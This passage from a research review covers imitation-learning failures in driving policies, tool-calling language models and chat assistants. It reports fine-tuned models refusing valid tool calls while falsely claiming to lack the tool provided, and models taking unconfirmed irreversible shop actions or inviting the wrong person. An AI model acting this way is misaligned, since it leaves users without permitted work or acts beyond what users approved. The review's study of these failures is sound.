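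DAgger also can't provide labels for situations the learner never reaches. If a robot arm practices only with valid instructions, it will never face a request for a missing cup, so the expert will never label one.

### Whether the squared growth is inevitable

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the squared growth is not inevitable. They analyze behavior cloning with log loss, the cross-entropy loss from the worked example, and prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

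$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

In this formula, $J$ is total reward, so higher is better. $R$ is the maximum reward for one drive, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. If the maximum reward per step is 1, then $R = T$ and the loss grows in proportion to the length of the drive.

The proof compares whole drives by the expert and the clone, assuming that both start in the same place and meet the same chance events. Until they first disagree, they visit the same situations, so the probability that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is driving. Training on $n$ complete drives limits that probability, and a drive with a disagreement loses at most $R$. This is compatible with the older bound, which takes the error per step as given. Under Foster and colleagues' conditions, the chance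 of any disagreement in a drive doesn't increase with its length, so the error per step has to shrink as drives get longer.

The conditions are that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner's set of policies includes the expert's, and the policy uses the same parameters at every step. If the expert's behavior varies, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with $T^2$ in the worst case. If no available policy matches the expert, longer tasks can again hurt the clone's performance. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the clone noticeably worse, but each clone had the same network architecture as its expert, so a matching policy was guaranteed to exist. Human drivers vary, and they notice things that cameras miss, so real driving probably violates at least two of these conditions.

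Even when the conditions hold, the theorem shows only that the clone will rarely stray, not that it can recover when it does. A gust of wind or a patch of ice can still push the car into a situation its demonstrations never covered.

### Adding artificial swerves

The self-driving company Waymo tested recovery, among other things, in *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018). The network planned the car's path from a top-down drawing of the road and nearby vehicles. It learned from about 60 days' worth of continuous driving.

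To supply the missing examples, Bansal and colleagues took recorded stretches of driving and shifted the car's position at the midpoint by up to half a meter along each axis, turning it by up to 60 degrees. They then fitted a smooth path that led back to the original endpoint. They gave these examples a tenth of the normal weight in training so that the network wouldn't learn to swerve.

The team tested several versions in 20 simulated scenarios that began with the car off-center and approaching a curve. The plain clone never recovered. Adding the artificial swerves, with no other change, let it recover in the half with lower starting speeds, so the missing examples were one cause of the failure. The network recovered in all 20 only when training also penalized collisions and leaving the road and put less emphasis on imitation.

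The usual offline test would have ranked the worse model higher. On recordings of ordinary driving, the plain clone planned paths closer to the human's than the final model did, although the final model drove far better.

However, a driving policy can sometimes recover from a mistake even if it was never shown how. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes a cloned policy that left the road in a simulator, steered back and continued along its route, although its training data contained no recovery demonstrations. The paper didn't measure how often this happened, so this is only weak evidence that ordinary driving data can teach networks to recover.

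### Stopped cars that stay stopped

A car waiting at a red light for 30 seconds produces 300 records at ten per second. Only the last few show the driver pressing the throttle while the speed is still zero. A policy that uses only the car's speed can therefore be correct on about 99% of these records by predicting that a stopped car stays stopped, but a car driven by that policy may never start again after it stops.

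In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) call this the inertia problem. They trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving by an expert program in one town of the CARLA simulator. Each policy received a camera image, the car's speed and a direction such as "turn left". They then tested the policies in the same town and in a new one, with familiar and new weather. They counted an inertia failure when the car stood still with no throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out.

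Inertia failures became more common as training data increased. Codevilla and colleagues plot these failures without giving exact figures, but they list how many episodes timed out for any reason. The figures below are for streets with no other cars or pedestrians.

| Test condition | Success, 10 hours | Success, 100 hours | Timeouts, 10 hours | Timeouts, 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town, familiar weather | 97.3% | 96.3% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
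| Training town, new weather | 98.7% | 98.7% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| New town, familiar weather | 66.0% | 72.3% | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| New town, new weather | 90.7% | 55.3% | 4.0% | 42.0% |

The large increase in timeouts is in the least familiar setting, where visual cues are probably hardest to use but speed is just as easy to read. In the new town with familiar weather, timeouts fell, so extra data don't always increase them.

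The policy trained on 100 hours stood still more often than the one trained on 10 hours, but it also ran more red lights. In the new town with new weather, it committed violations at 78% of traffic lights, compared with 64% for the 10-hour policy. How often stopping appears in the data doesn't determine whether a policy will stop at the right time. According to the gradient argument, a model's probability for an act moves toward the act's share among the cases it treats as alike. If it groups cases by speed, it will stop too much when the car is slow and too little when a light turns red.

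The policy needs the speed input to decide whether to accelerate or brake, so Codevilla and colleagues kept it and trained the network to also predict the car's speed from the image. The two tasks share image-processing layers, which pushes those layers to pick up visual signs of a suitable speed, such as open road, curves and traffic lights. Some inertia failures remained, but in the new town with new weather, the change raised success from 66% to 90% on empty streets, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic.

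The same kind of shortcut can also produce too little stopping. Bansal and colleagues note that a network given the car's past motion may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down, because in the demonstrations the human has always begun to brake. A network that learns this never stops when it drives, since no human is there to start braking. They hid the past motion in half of the training examples, and the resulting models stopped at signs.

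Hiding an input can also lead a policy to find another shortcut. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a drone policy had learned to copy its last velocity command. When the team withheld that command, the policy relied on the measured velocity instead. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly needed a separate fix for each shortcut, unless they could query an expert, as DAgger does.

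### Rewards, and what driving systems do now

Waymo later added a reward for safe driving. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) combined imitation with reinforcement learning, in which a policy practices in simulation and becomes more likely to take actions that earn reward. Their reward penalized only getting too close to other vehicles or the road's edge, and they relied on imitation for everything else. The training data came from over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco.

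On the hardest 1% of test scenarios, the plain clone crashed or left the road 5.8% of the time and the combined policy 2.6%. An imitation method that also practiced in simulation, but without this reward, failed 4.2% of the time. This suggests that part of the gain came from practice and part from the reward, though the methods also differed in other ways.

Across all scenarios, the combined policy also traveled only 88% as far along the route as the human driver, compared with 98% for the clone. It received no reward for progress. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues found that adding a small one restored much of the lost distance with little loss of safety, while a large one made performance worse.

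Imitation is still the usual starting point. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) notes that recent vision-language driving models still learn mainly from fixed recordings. Like much current work, it adds a stage of training on the policy's own driving. *OPTED* (2026) describes a DAgger-style version of this stage, designed to need far less simulation than reinforcement learning. *Lao Siji* (2026) trains on human logs, logs with the car's position shifted, and situations from the policy's own drives, each paired with a teacher's recovery path.

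Another approach, self-play, trains the policy in simulation against copies of itself, so it needs no recovery demonstrations. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares two versions of the same driving model, each starting near the edge of the road. The version trained by self-play slows down and steers back, while the version trained to imitate expert logs drifts off. This is only one illustrated scene, but it fits the difference in training, because such positions come up often in self-play and rarely in expert logs.

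When a human takes over from a self-driving car on the road, they provide a real correction, but these corrections tend to come late. A recording that begins before the takeover includes the car's own poor driving, so a policy that copies it learns to wait too long. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) describes moving the correction earlier in half-second steps. Some of the shifted paths run off the road, so the system also generates alternatives from the model's own plans and scores all the candidates before training on them.

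## Tool-calling models that call a tool when none fits

Unlike a robot arm or a car, a language model that operates software can write a sentence instead of acting. An application gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the parameters it needs. To use one, the model writes a tool call, which is structured text that names the tool and fills in its parameters. The application runs the call and returns the result, which the model uses to answer the user. If no tool can do what the user wants, the model should say so. If a suitable tool needs a value that the user left out, the model should ask for it.

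The robot policies seem never to have learned to hold still, but some language models already decline unsuitable tools fairly reliably before developers fine-tune them on demonstrations of tool use. Researchers can therefore measure how much of this ability the models lose in fine-tuning.

### The irrelevance test

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) is a widely used set of tests for tool calling. Most of its prompts come with a suitable tool, and the scorer compares the model's call with a reference. In the irrelevance category, none of the tools can do the job, and the right response is to call nothing. *Hammer* (Lin, Wen et al., 2024) gives a minimal example in which the user asks for 1 + 2 and the only tool multiplies two integers, so a model that calls it gets 2 instead of 3.

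When models call a tool though none fits, they usually choose one that seems relevant to the query. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) examined these errors in three fine-tuned models and found that the tool's name or parameters always overlapped with the query. For example, one model answered a question about traffic laws in Texas by calling a tool for searching lawsuits. The three models made only 17, 11 and 6 such errors on 240 prompts, so a model fine-tuned for tool use can still do well at recognizing when no tool fits.

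A high irrelevance score on BFCL doesn't always mean that a model declines well, because the benchmark counts any response without a parseable call as a correct decline. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, tested Phi-4-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model that scored 100% on irrelevance and 0% on every category that needed a call. It often wrote its calls in a form the scorer couldn't parse. With a more lenient parser, its irrelevance score dropped to 87.5%. An irrelevance score is therefore informative only alongside a score for making the right calls.

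### Before and after fine-tuning

Kovalenko and Redchych built EffectWorld, a simulated office assistant with 18 tools for contacts, calendar, email and tasks. Each tool is labelled with what it does, such as reading data or taking an irreversible action. A program can then replay a model's calls and check, for example, whether the model asked for confirmation before sending an email.

They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model that already followed instructions and called tools, on about 6,000 demonstrations from EffectWorld and 14,999 from public tool-use datasets. The EffectWorld demonstrations included some non-completion acts, such as asking for a missing meeting time or for confirmation before deleting an event, and some requests that plainly needed no tool. But all 14,999 public demonstrations contained a tool call. Neither set included a request that was on the same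 topic as an offered tool but that the tool couldn't serve.

After fine-tuning, the model declined 75.0% of BFCL's irrelevance prompts, down from 88.8%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 9.2 to 18.8 percentage points, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain it. On a separate set of user-contributed irrelevance prompts, the rate fell from 81.1% to 74.4%. Accuracy on simple Python calls barely changed, from 95.5% to 95.3%.

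The wrong calls were plausible. The fine-tuned model called a tool that computes the internal rate of return when asked for an external rate of return, and a mortgage calculator when asked about compound interest. When asked for a lion's dominant genetic trait, it entered "Lion" as the identifier of a genetic variant.

The size of the loss varied between models. Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model from the same family, fell from 81.2% to 35.4% with the same training recipe. Phi-4-mini fell from 87.5% under the lenient reader to 73.8%. Falcon3-3B declined only 34.6% of the prompts before fine-tuning and 34.2% afterwards, so it doesn't always reduce declining.

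### Two ways to add declining to the data

The drop alone doesn't show that missing examples caused it, because fine-tuning also introduced new tools, wording and a different mix of tasks, any of which could have weakened the models' tendency to decline. Kovalenko and Redchych therefore trained more versions of Qwen3-4B from the same starting point, with the same settings and almost the same number of examples, and changed one part of the data in each.

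In one version, they replaced 299 of the 2,987 EffectWorld training tasks with tasks whose tool was missing from the list, and demonstrated a short reply naming the missing capability. The BFCL irrelevance score stayed at 75.0%, and the score on the user-contributed prompts fell further, to 66.4%.

Another version used near misses, where an offered tool shares the topic of the request but can't do the job. The procedure had four steps:

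1. Take a request from the public data that the original demonstration answered with a call, and remove all its tools.
2. Offer one to three tools from other demonstrations that are close in topic, but not near-duplicates of the right tool.
3. Give the result to the base model and keep it only if the base model declines.
4. Use the base model's own reply as the demonstration.

The base model declined 3,831 of 6,000 candidates, and 1,500 of these replaced other public examples in the training data. The irrelevance score rose to 89.6%, about the same as the base model's.

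| Version of Qwen3-4B | Declines irrelevance prompts | Declines user-contributed irrelevance prompts | Accuracy when a call is needed | Shop tasks handled correctly | Unconfirmed irreversible actions in shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 88.8% | 81.1% | 88.0% | 74.4% | 7 |
| Unfiltered data | 95.8% | 87.6% | 31.4% | 79.0% | 37 |
| Filtered data | 75.0% | 74.4% | 84.8% | 82.6% | 24 |
| Filtered, with tool-absent examples | 75.0% | 66.4% | 87.0% | 77.9% | 42 |
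| Filtered, with near-miss examples | 89.6% | 77.6% | 86.7% | 73.9% | 64 |

(The "filtered data" row is the fine-tuned model described so far. The shop is a second test domain.)

Training on near-miss examples made the model better at telling when a tool fits. On 1,311 user-contributed prompts that needed a call, the version trained without near misses failed to call 29 times, and the version trained with them failed 19 times. A lower bias toward calling would, by itself, have increased these failures. In the filtered data, a shared topic between prompt and tool always led to a call, so training didn't reward checking whether the tool could do the job.

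Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that a model trained on examples of declining learns to decline in new cases that share the cue in those examples. A model that learns to decline because a tool is absent doesn't learn to decline when an unsuitable tool is present. The robot policies trained to hold still had the same limitation when they faced impossible requests.

Results on a harder set of office tasks also support this reading. In some of these tasks, users asked the assistant to reply to someone who had never written to them. The base model handled 74.5% of these correctly, and the version trained on filtered data only 19.1%. Adding the tool-absent examples raised the rate to 57.5%, so what the model learned from them about missing things carried over to missing senders. However, the near-miss examples also raised the rate, to 51.1%, so the transfer doesn't follow the cue perfectly.

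The two kinds of examples also differ in ways that make the comparison less reliable. Each EffectWorld task appears in training twice, in two formats, so 299 tasks gave about 600 examples of declining, compared with 1,500 near misses. The near misses also covered a much wider range of tools. The base model had written the near-miss replies, so part of the benefit may come from training the model on its original behavior. Training on 1,500 of the base model's own replies to ordinary requests would help test this. Still, the gain of 14.6 points over the filtered data shows that changing 7% of the examples can prevent the loss on this test.

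The tool-absent examples made smaller models decline too often. On the unseen shop tools, Falcon3-3B went from 6.20 calls per task to 0.01, and its success rate fell from 35.4% to 17.4%.

Lin and colleagues had found a similar trade-off in 2024. When they fine-tuned small models on a public dataset of 60,000 tool-calling examples, the models got better at calling tools but worse at detecting when the tools were irrelevant. They took 7,500 of the examples, removed the correct function from each list of available tools and replaced the answer with an empty list. They chose this number by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples with varying shares of these modified ones. A larger share made the model better at declining but worse at calling, and about 10% gave the best overall result.

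Their method resembles the tool-absent recipe that failed to improve Qwen3-4B on irrelevance prompts. The difference in results may depend on which tools remain on the list. Removing an addition tool can leave a multiplication tool, which is closely related but does the wrong operation, while removing the email tool from an office assistant leaves a calendar, which is less similar. Lin and colleagues did not test these cases separately.

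### The price in confirmations

EffectWorld also includes an online shop with 17 tools that never appear in training. Paying for an order, canceling one and requesting a refund are irreversible, so the assistant should propose each action and wait for the user to confirm. In 547 tasks, the base model took 7 such actions without confirmation. The version trained on filtered data took 24, and the version with near misses took 64.

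The near-miss version handled 73.9% of the shop tasks correctly, down from 82.6% without the near misses. Success on refunds for delivered orders fell from 86% to 5%, and on purchases from 32% to 7%. Kovalenko and Redchych suggest that training on a strict choice between calling and declining made the model skip the confirmation step that belongs between them. They didn't test this explanation.

The training data did include many examples of asking for confirmation with the office tools. The base model made 94 unconfirmed irreversible calls in 498 office tasks, and fine-tuning eliminated them. But in the shop, the fine-tuned models asked for confirmation less often than the base model. They apparently tied confirmation to particular tools instead of to whether the action was irreversible.

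To weaken that link, Kovalenko and Redchych wrote each tool's effect into its description and renamed the office tools in a third of the EffectWorld demonstrations. Unconfirmed actions in the shop fell from 24 to 19, a change that could be due to chance, although the share of purchases made after a confirmation rose from 32% to 50%.

### Refusals that spread to everything

The first version of the training data had the opposite effect. It contained a larger variety of public examples without a call, including about 780 from one dataset with stock refusals such as "I don't have access to tools that...". After training on this mix, the model made no call on 374 of 400 simple Python prompts, each of which came with a suitable tool. The base model had made a call on all 400. In 255 of the 374 cases, the model's response was that it lacked access to the tool provided.

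The model's scores on the office tasks did not reveal this problem, since it completed 99.4% of the tasks that resembled its training data. Its irrelevance score of 95.8% was the best of any version, but only because it declined almost everything.

Kovalenko and Redchych removed 1,751 public demonstrations that contained refusal templates. They also limited how many public examples could begin without a call, and removed an arithmetic question answered without a tool. The model trained on the filtered mix again made a call on all 400 simple prompts. Because they made the three changes together, the experiment doesn't show how much of the problem came from the templates alone.

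By their account, the drop to 75.0% happened because the filter also removed the examples that had taught the model when to decline. A developer who filters only for stock refusals can easily remove sensible refusals along with bad ones, because the two often use the same words. They differ in whether the tools on the list could have served the request.

### Training against bad actions

A developer can train a model away from bad examples instead of adding good ones. Kovalenko and Redchych assembled 7,580 pairs, each containing a good and a bad next turn for the same conversation. The bad turns included calling the wrong tool, acting on a guessed value, skipping confirmation and refusing when a tool call was right.

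They compared three training methods. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the bad turn. Negative preference optimization (NPO) does the same but limits how far the probability can fall. Direct preference optimization (DPO) increases the model's preference for the good turn over the bad one. Each run started from the model trained on filtered data and lasted 300 steps. A control run continued supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for 300 steps without the bad turns.

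| Continued training | Declines irrelevance prompts | Harder office tasks | Shop tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT control | 77.5% | 81.3% | 83.7% |
| Unlikelihood | 66.2% | 77.8% | 62.9% |
| NPO | 58.3% | 77.4% | 71.3% |
| DPO | 69.2% | 78.7% | 67.1% |

None of the three methods beat the control on these tests, though DPO led to the fewest unconfirmed actions in the shop, 5 compared with the control's 24. When Kovalenko and Redchych limited unlikelihood training to the refusal pairs, success in the shop rose to 87.8%, better than the control, but the irrelevance score fell to 36.2%. In those pairs, the call was always the good response and the refusal the bad one, and all but one kind of shop task needs a call.

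This is weak evidence against preference training in general, because none of the pairs covered a near miss where declining was the good turn and calling a tool was the bad one. The refusal pairs, the largest group, pushed the model toward calling.

Qwen3-4B also seems never to have learned to ask which person a user means. In some of the experiments' office tasks, two contacts shared a first name and the user didn't specify which one. The assistant had to ask before changing anything, and even a correct guess counted as a failure. Every version scored 0%, including the base model, and one fine-tuned version invited the wrong person to a meeting in 22 of 45 tasks. The base model never showed this ability on these tasks, so fine-tuning can't have suppressed it, and the pairs that penalized guessing didn't teach it either.

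Kovalenko and Redchych froze the original weights and trained only small adapters, which are sets of added weights (about 26 million parameters for Qwen3-4B). They tested no model above 4 billion parameters. They trained most versions with one random seed and repeated the control, unlikelihood and NPO runs with a second. The unlikelihood results held up, but the NPO results varied considerably. Larger models, or models whose original weights are also trained, could lose more or less of their ability to decline.

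### Choosing between a call, a question and an admission

BFCL's irrelevance test checks only whether a model makes a call, not what it does instead. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) distinguishes four responses: calling a tool, asking a follow-up question, admitting that the request is beyond the available tools, and answering directly. Every question in the test requires live data, a database or some other tool, so a direct answer is always made up.

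The team started with user-contributed BFCL questions and had a language model write two variants. One leaves out a required value, so the right response is to ask for it. The other is a related question that the tools can't answer. For instance, a question about grades might be paired with a tool that looks up student records. The main version of the test has 3,652 questions and compares the probabilities that a model gives to four prepared responses.

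Existing models failed in different ways. Llama 3.1 70B chose a tool call for 1,009 of the 1,062 questions with a missing value. Qwen 2.5 72B responded with a follow-up question in 684 of those cases. But it did the same in 599 of the 1,295 cases where no tool could help, and its response acknowledged this in only 56. A general tendency to call tools can explain the Llama result but not Qwen's 599 follow-up questions, which were errors because no further information from the user would have made the tool suitable.

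Ross and colleagues attribute much of this to public training datasets, which they say contain many examples where a model has tools and uses them, but far fewer where it has tools and shouldn't use them. They mention Glaive v2 as the only public training set that covers both unsuitable tools and missing information. The unfiltered Qwen3-4B data does include stock refusals, but they appear without a consistent cue, so they can't teach a model when to decline.

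Some newer datasets deliberately leave these cases out. For *UniToolCall*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined ten public datasets and some synthetic data into a training set of about 390,000 examples. They filtered out items with missing calls and subsets marked as irrelevant. Their evaluation also excludes BFCL's irrelevance prompts and dialogues where the user must supply missing values. These exclusions make sense because they wanted to measure whether a model writes the correct call. But a developer who used only this evaluation wouldn't notice if training had made a model worse at declining or asking.

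To test whether better data would help, Ross and colleagues fine-tuned two models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained a baseline version on public tool-use data and a second version on a similar mix with the When2Call training examples added. For the third version, they trained the baseline further with reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), which uses a chosen and a rejected response to each question. The table shows the results for the 8B model, with the first three rows calculated from its choices on When2Call.

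| 8B model | Baseline SFT | SFT with When2Call | Baseline, then RPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls when a call is right | 97.4% | 88.3% | 76.6% |
| Asks when a value is missing | 27.1% | 70.8% | 64.1% |
| Admits when no tool fits | 16.8% | 40.2% | 65.6% |
| BFCL, accuracy when a call is needed | 62.2% | 57.5% | 62.5% |
| BFCL, declines irrelevance prompts | 36.3% | 61.0% | 78.1% |

Adding examples to plain SFT more than doubled the rates of asking and admitting, but it reduced calling accuracy on BFCL by 4.7 points for the 8B model and 6.2 points for the 4B model. With RPO, the 4B model lost 3.9 points and the 8B model lost none. Ross and colleagues therefore recommend preference training as the better way to balance calling and holding back.

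That advantage looks smaller in the model's choices on When2Call, where the 8B model trained with RPO picked the correct call less often than either SFT version. It responded that it couldn't help in 138 of the 1,295 cases where it had a suitable tool and all the information it needed, compared with 9 for SFT with When2Call. It was also slightly less likely to ask for a missing value. Most of its improvement over SFT came from declining when no tool fit.

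The experiment also doesn't isolate the training method. The RPO data contained more examples than the When2Call data used for SFT, and included extra pairs in which a correct call was preferred to one with missing or altered parameters. These pairs may have protected calling accuracy on BFCL. Ross and colleagues also didn't test the two models before any tool training. Their results show that ordinary tool-use data left the models poor at asking and declining, and that targeted examples helped, but not that the ordinary data had suppressed either behavior.

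### Does next-token training itself teach guessing?

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) instead blame the training objective. In *Learning to Ask*, they argue that models invent missing parameter values because they learn by predicting the next token. If a user asks for today's weather without naming a city, the model invents one because the weather tool requires a location.

Missing information is a common problem in requests. The team asked ten volunteers to write a total of 1,000 requests for 100 real software services, then classified the faulty ones. Of these, 56.0% lacked key information, 17.3% contained errors, 15.3% asked for something the tools couldn't do, and 11.3% were ambiguous.

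Wang and colleagues did not train any models to test their explanation, but other experiments offer evidence about it. Ross and colleagues used SFT, which is next-token training, for both the baseline and the version with added examples. With the added examples, the 8B model's rate of asking for missing values rose from 27.1% to 70.8%. Kovalenko and Redchych also kept the loss the same, and got irrelevance scores of 89.6% with near misses and 75.0% without them. If the objective itself taught models to guess, changing the examples shouldn't make such a difference.

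A weaker and more plausible claim is that next-token training teaches a model to fill in parameters when every call in the training data has complete ones. That claim is about the data, though, and the EffectWorld results fit it. The EffectWorld demonstrations included questions about missing meeting times, and training on the filtered mix raised Qwen3-4B's success on BFCL conversations with a missing parameter from 15.5% to 22.5%.

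Wang and colleagues' own remedy involved no training. Before each call, they prompted the model to check whether the request was clear and complete, with instructions and examples for each kind of problem. In one setup, GPT-4o's rate of asking the expected question about missing information rose from 52% to 90%. For requests with several possible meanings, it rose from 18% to 80%. GPT-4o could therefore recognize many of these problems but didn't respond to them by default, much like the assistants that could identify ambiguous questions but rarely asked about them. (Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for asking.)

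Prompting has drawbacks too. With one search method, Gemini 1.5 Flash asked more than five irrelevant or repeated questions per request when information was missing. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) tested telling models that tools are optional and that they should answer from their own knowledge if the tool is unsuitable. With this instruction, the share of questions that Llama 3.3 70B answered when it had only an unsuitable tool rose by 45.6 percentage points. But the instruction also reduced how often GPT-OSS 20B used a tool it needed, from 94.4% to 72.4%.

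Writing one token at a time may still contribute to guessing, because once a model has started a call, the format requires a value for each parameter. The model therefore has to decide to ask before it starts the call. Santillana (2026), in *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open*, measured how likely a Spanish-language security model with 1.1 billion parameters was to start a call. The model gave the marker that opens a tool call a probability of at most about 0.0001, even when a call was right. After 2,202 steps of further fine-tuning, the probability was above 0.99 on the examples he checked.

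The fine-tuned model then called tools too readily. On prompts that mentioned a software vulnerability or a shell command but didn't require a tool, it answered without calling one only 17% of the time. A smaller model from the same series, which had no separate fine-tuning stage, did so 9% of the time. Santillana did not train a version with more examples of such prompts answered in plain text, so his results don't show whether more examples would have taught the model when not to call a tool.

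## Chat assistants that answer instead of asking

A tool call needs a value for every parameter, so a gap in the request is visible. But a chat assistant can answer almost any request, however vague, by choosing one interpretation. Someone who asks what to pack for a trip without naming the destination will get a packing list, with no sign that it is a guess.

A clarifying question checks what the other person meant, to prevent a misunderstanding. If a student describes being leader of the class, "like the president or mayor", a teacher might ask whether that means head girl. A follow-up question asks for more about something the listener already understands, as when someone mentions a new job and the listener asks whether they are happy about it. Follow-up questions usually sound natural after "O.K.", as in "O.K., are you happy about it?", while clarifying questions usually sound odd, as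 in "O.K., do you mean head girl?" Only the clarifying question is clearly a non-completion act, since asking follow-up questions is often the job itself for a counselor or tutor.

### A model in the expert's seat

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-3.5 with people in the same conversations. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections, which covered emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. At each turn of the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then labeled the clarifying questions, follow-up questions and bare acknowledgements such as "I see" in the human and model messages. These are three "grounding acts", which help people establish that they understand each other.

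GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely to contain a grounding act. In emotional-support talk, people asked a clarifying question in 3.05% of their turns and the model in 0.0%. In the lessons, the figures were 3.77% and 0.57%. (The 77.5% averages the drops for the three acts. The rates listed for each dataset imply smaller drops, about half for follow-ups.)

Even the people rarely asked for clarification, so a model that asked all the time would match them no better. Shaikh and colleagues therefore also used Cohen's kappa to measure whether the model and the human used an act at the same points. On their scale, 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement, and GPT-3.5 averaged 0.23 for clarifying questions.

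### Which stage of training is responsible

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so the paper's attempt to find the stage of training that causes the gap matters more here. Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, an open model, with SFT on UltraChat, a collection of synthetic chats, and then with DPO on pairs of better and worse responses from UltraFeedback, another synthetic dataset. They also tested existing versions of Llama 7B trained on human feedback, some with DPO and some with PPO, a reinforcement learning method. All the models wrote the supporter's turns in the emotional-support conversations.

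| Who writes the supporter's turns | Follow-ups | Clarifying questions | Agreement with people on when to clarify |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.9% | 3.05% | 48.5 |
| Mistral 7B, SFT | 20.0% | 0.47% | 12.4 |
| Mistral 7B, SFT and DPO | 16.0% | 0.93% | 9.8 |
| Llama 7B, before SFT | 15.6% | 3.01% | 14.5 |
| Llama 7B, SFT | 15.2% | 2.24% | 14.4 |
| Llama 7B, SFT and DPO | 11.2% | 2.11% | 5.2 |
| Llama 7B, SFT and PPO | 12.1% | 2.58% | 6.5 |

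They conclude that SFT does not improve grounding and that preference optimization erodes it. Follow-ups fell in every comparison, which fits the second claim, but clarifying questions did not fall consistently. In Mistral, clarifying questions rose from 0.47% to 0.93%, with margins of error of 0.5 and 0.8 points, so DPO may not have changed them. In Llama, they fell slightly with DPO and rose slightly with PPO. The better evidence for erosion is that agreement with people declined for all three acts as DPO training on Mistral progressed, with an average correlation of −0.79 between training steps and agreement.

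We can learn little about imitation from the claim about SFT, because Shaikh and colleagues did not test Mistral before SFT. They found no trend across ten checkpoints spaced evenly through the SFT run. But if SFT changed the model's habits in the first tenth of the run, all ten checkpoints would come after the change. A change that early is quite possible, because the model that Luo and colleagues fine-tuned on English alone stopped writing French well before its hundredth update.

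Only the Llama rows include a model from before SFT. After SFT, clarifying questions fell from 3.01% to 2.24% of its turns, which is consistent with suppression. But 100 conversations of 22 messages contain only about 1,100 supporter turns, so the counts are roughly 33 and 25, a difference that chance could easily produce. Agreement on when to clarify didn't change. This experiment therefore neither shows that imitation training suppressed clarifying questions nor rules it out.

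Follow-up and clarifying questions should be counted separately. A GPT-3.5 variant trained by an older procedure asked follow-up questions about as often as people did (29.4%) but asked clarifying questions in only 0.12% of turns.

### How often the training data contain a question

Shaikh and colleagues also searched the training data for questions from the assistant. In UltraChat, 11.83% of samples contained one. They didn't count clarifying questions separately, so this figure is only an upper limit on how often the assistant asks for clarification. The true rate is probably well below it, because a sample can hold several assistant messages and the count includes offers such as "Would you like more detail?"

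A low count alone doesn't show that models learn the wrong habit from the data. Shaikh and colleagues don't report the share of vague requests that got a question in reply, which would be more useful. Still, the usual format leaves little room for questions. *When and What to Ask* (2026) notes that most training pipelines and benchmarks treat question answering as a single query followed by a single answer.

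The preference data discourage questions more directly. In UltraFeedback, 13.77% of the preferred responses contained a question, compared with 18.35% of the rejected ones. A judge who sees one response at a time has reason to rate a question lower, because its benefit appears only after the user replies. For this reason, *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) bases preference labels on later turns.

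Su and Cardie offer a similar explanation for why assistants that could identify ambiguous questions almost never asked about them. They argue that training rewards responses that annotators find helpful, so models learn not to point out ambiguities they have detected. They didn't test this explanation, and the models may have asked so rarely partly because the main prompt requested an answer.

When Su and Cardie supplied Wikipedia passages with each question, average accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 46% to 55%, but the models asked for clarification even less. The passages also made them more likely to judge a question unambiguous, without making them better at spotting the ambiguous ones. This suggests that models treat a passage as a cue to answer, even though a passage that contains an answer doesn't settle which question the user meant. They could easily learn this from ordinary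 question-answering data, where a passage nearly always comes with an answer.

### What happens in real conversations

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied logs from people using ChatGPT and Bing Chat. Users asked for clarification in 6% of their turns, while the assistants did so in 2% of theirs. Users also asked 15.6 times as many follow-ups as the assistants did.

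The threefold difference in clarification is between people in one role and models in another. To compare people and models in the same role, the team also analyzed MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues in which a person plays the assistant. Those human assistants clarified in 2% of their turns, the same rate as the models. The match may be a coincidence because the tasks differ, but the 2% rate by itself isn't evidence of a fault.

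Users' replies are better evidence. In the model logs, users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns, compared with 3% when a person played the assistant. The models also gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, while human assistants did so in 5%. Some of that extra text probably takes the place of a question, since an assistant that covers three readings of a request doesn't have to ask which one the user meant.

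The team built a benchmark called RIFTS from 1,740 opening requests in the logs. They trained a model to predict, from a request alone, whether the user's next message would correct the assistant, seek clarification, follow up, or do none of these. From the requests where the prediction was right, they selected those where the model was most confident. A response counts as correct if it asks a clarifying question where the user went on to correct the assistant or seek clarification, offers a follow-up where the user followed up, and does neither in the remaining cases.

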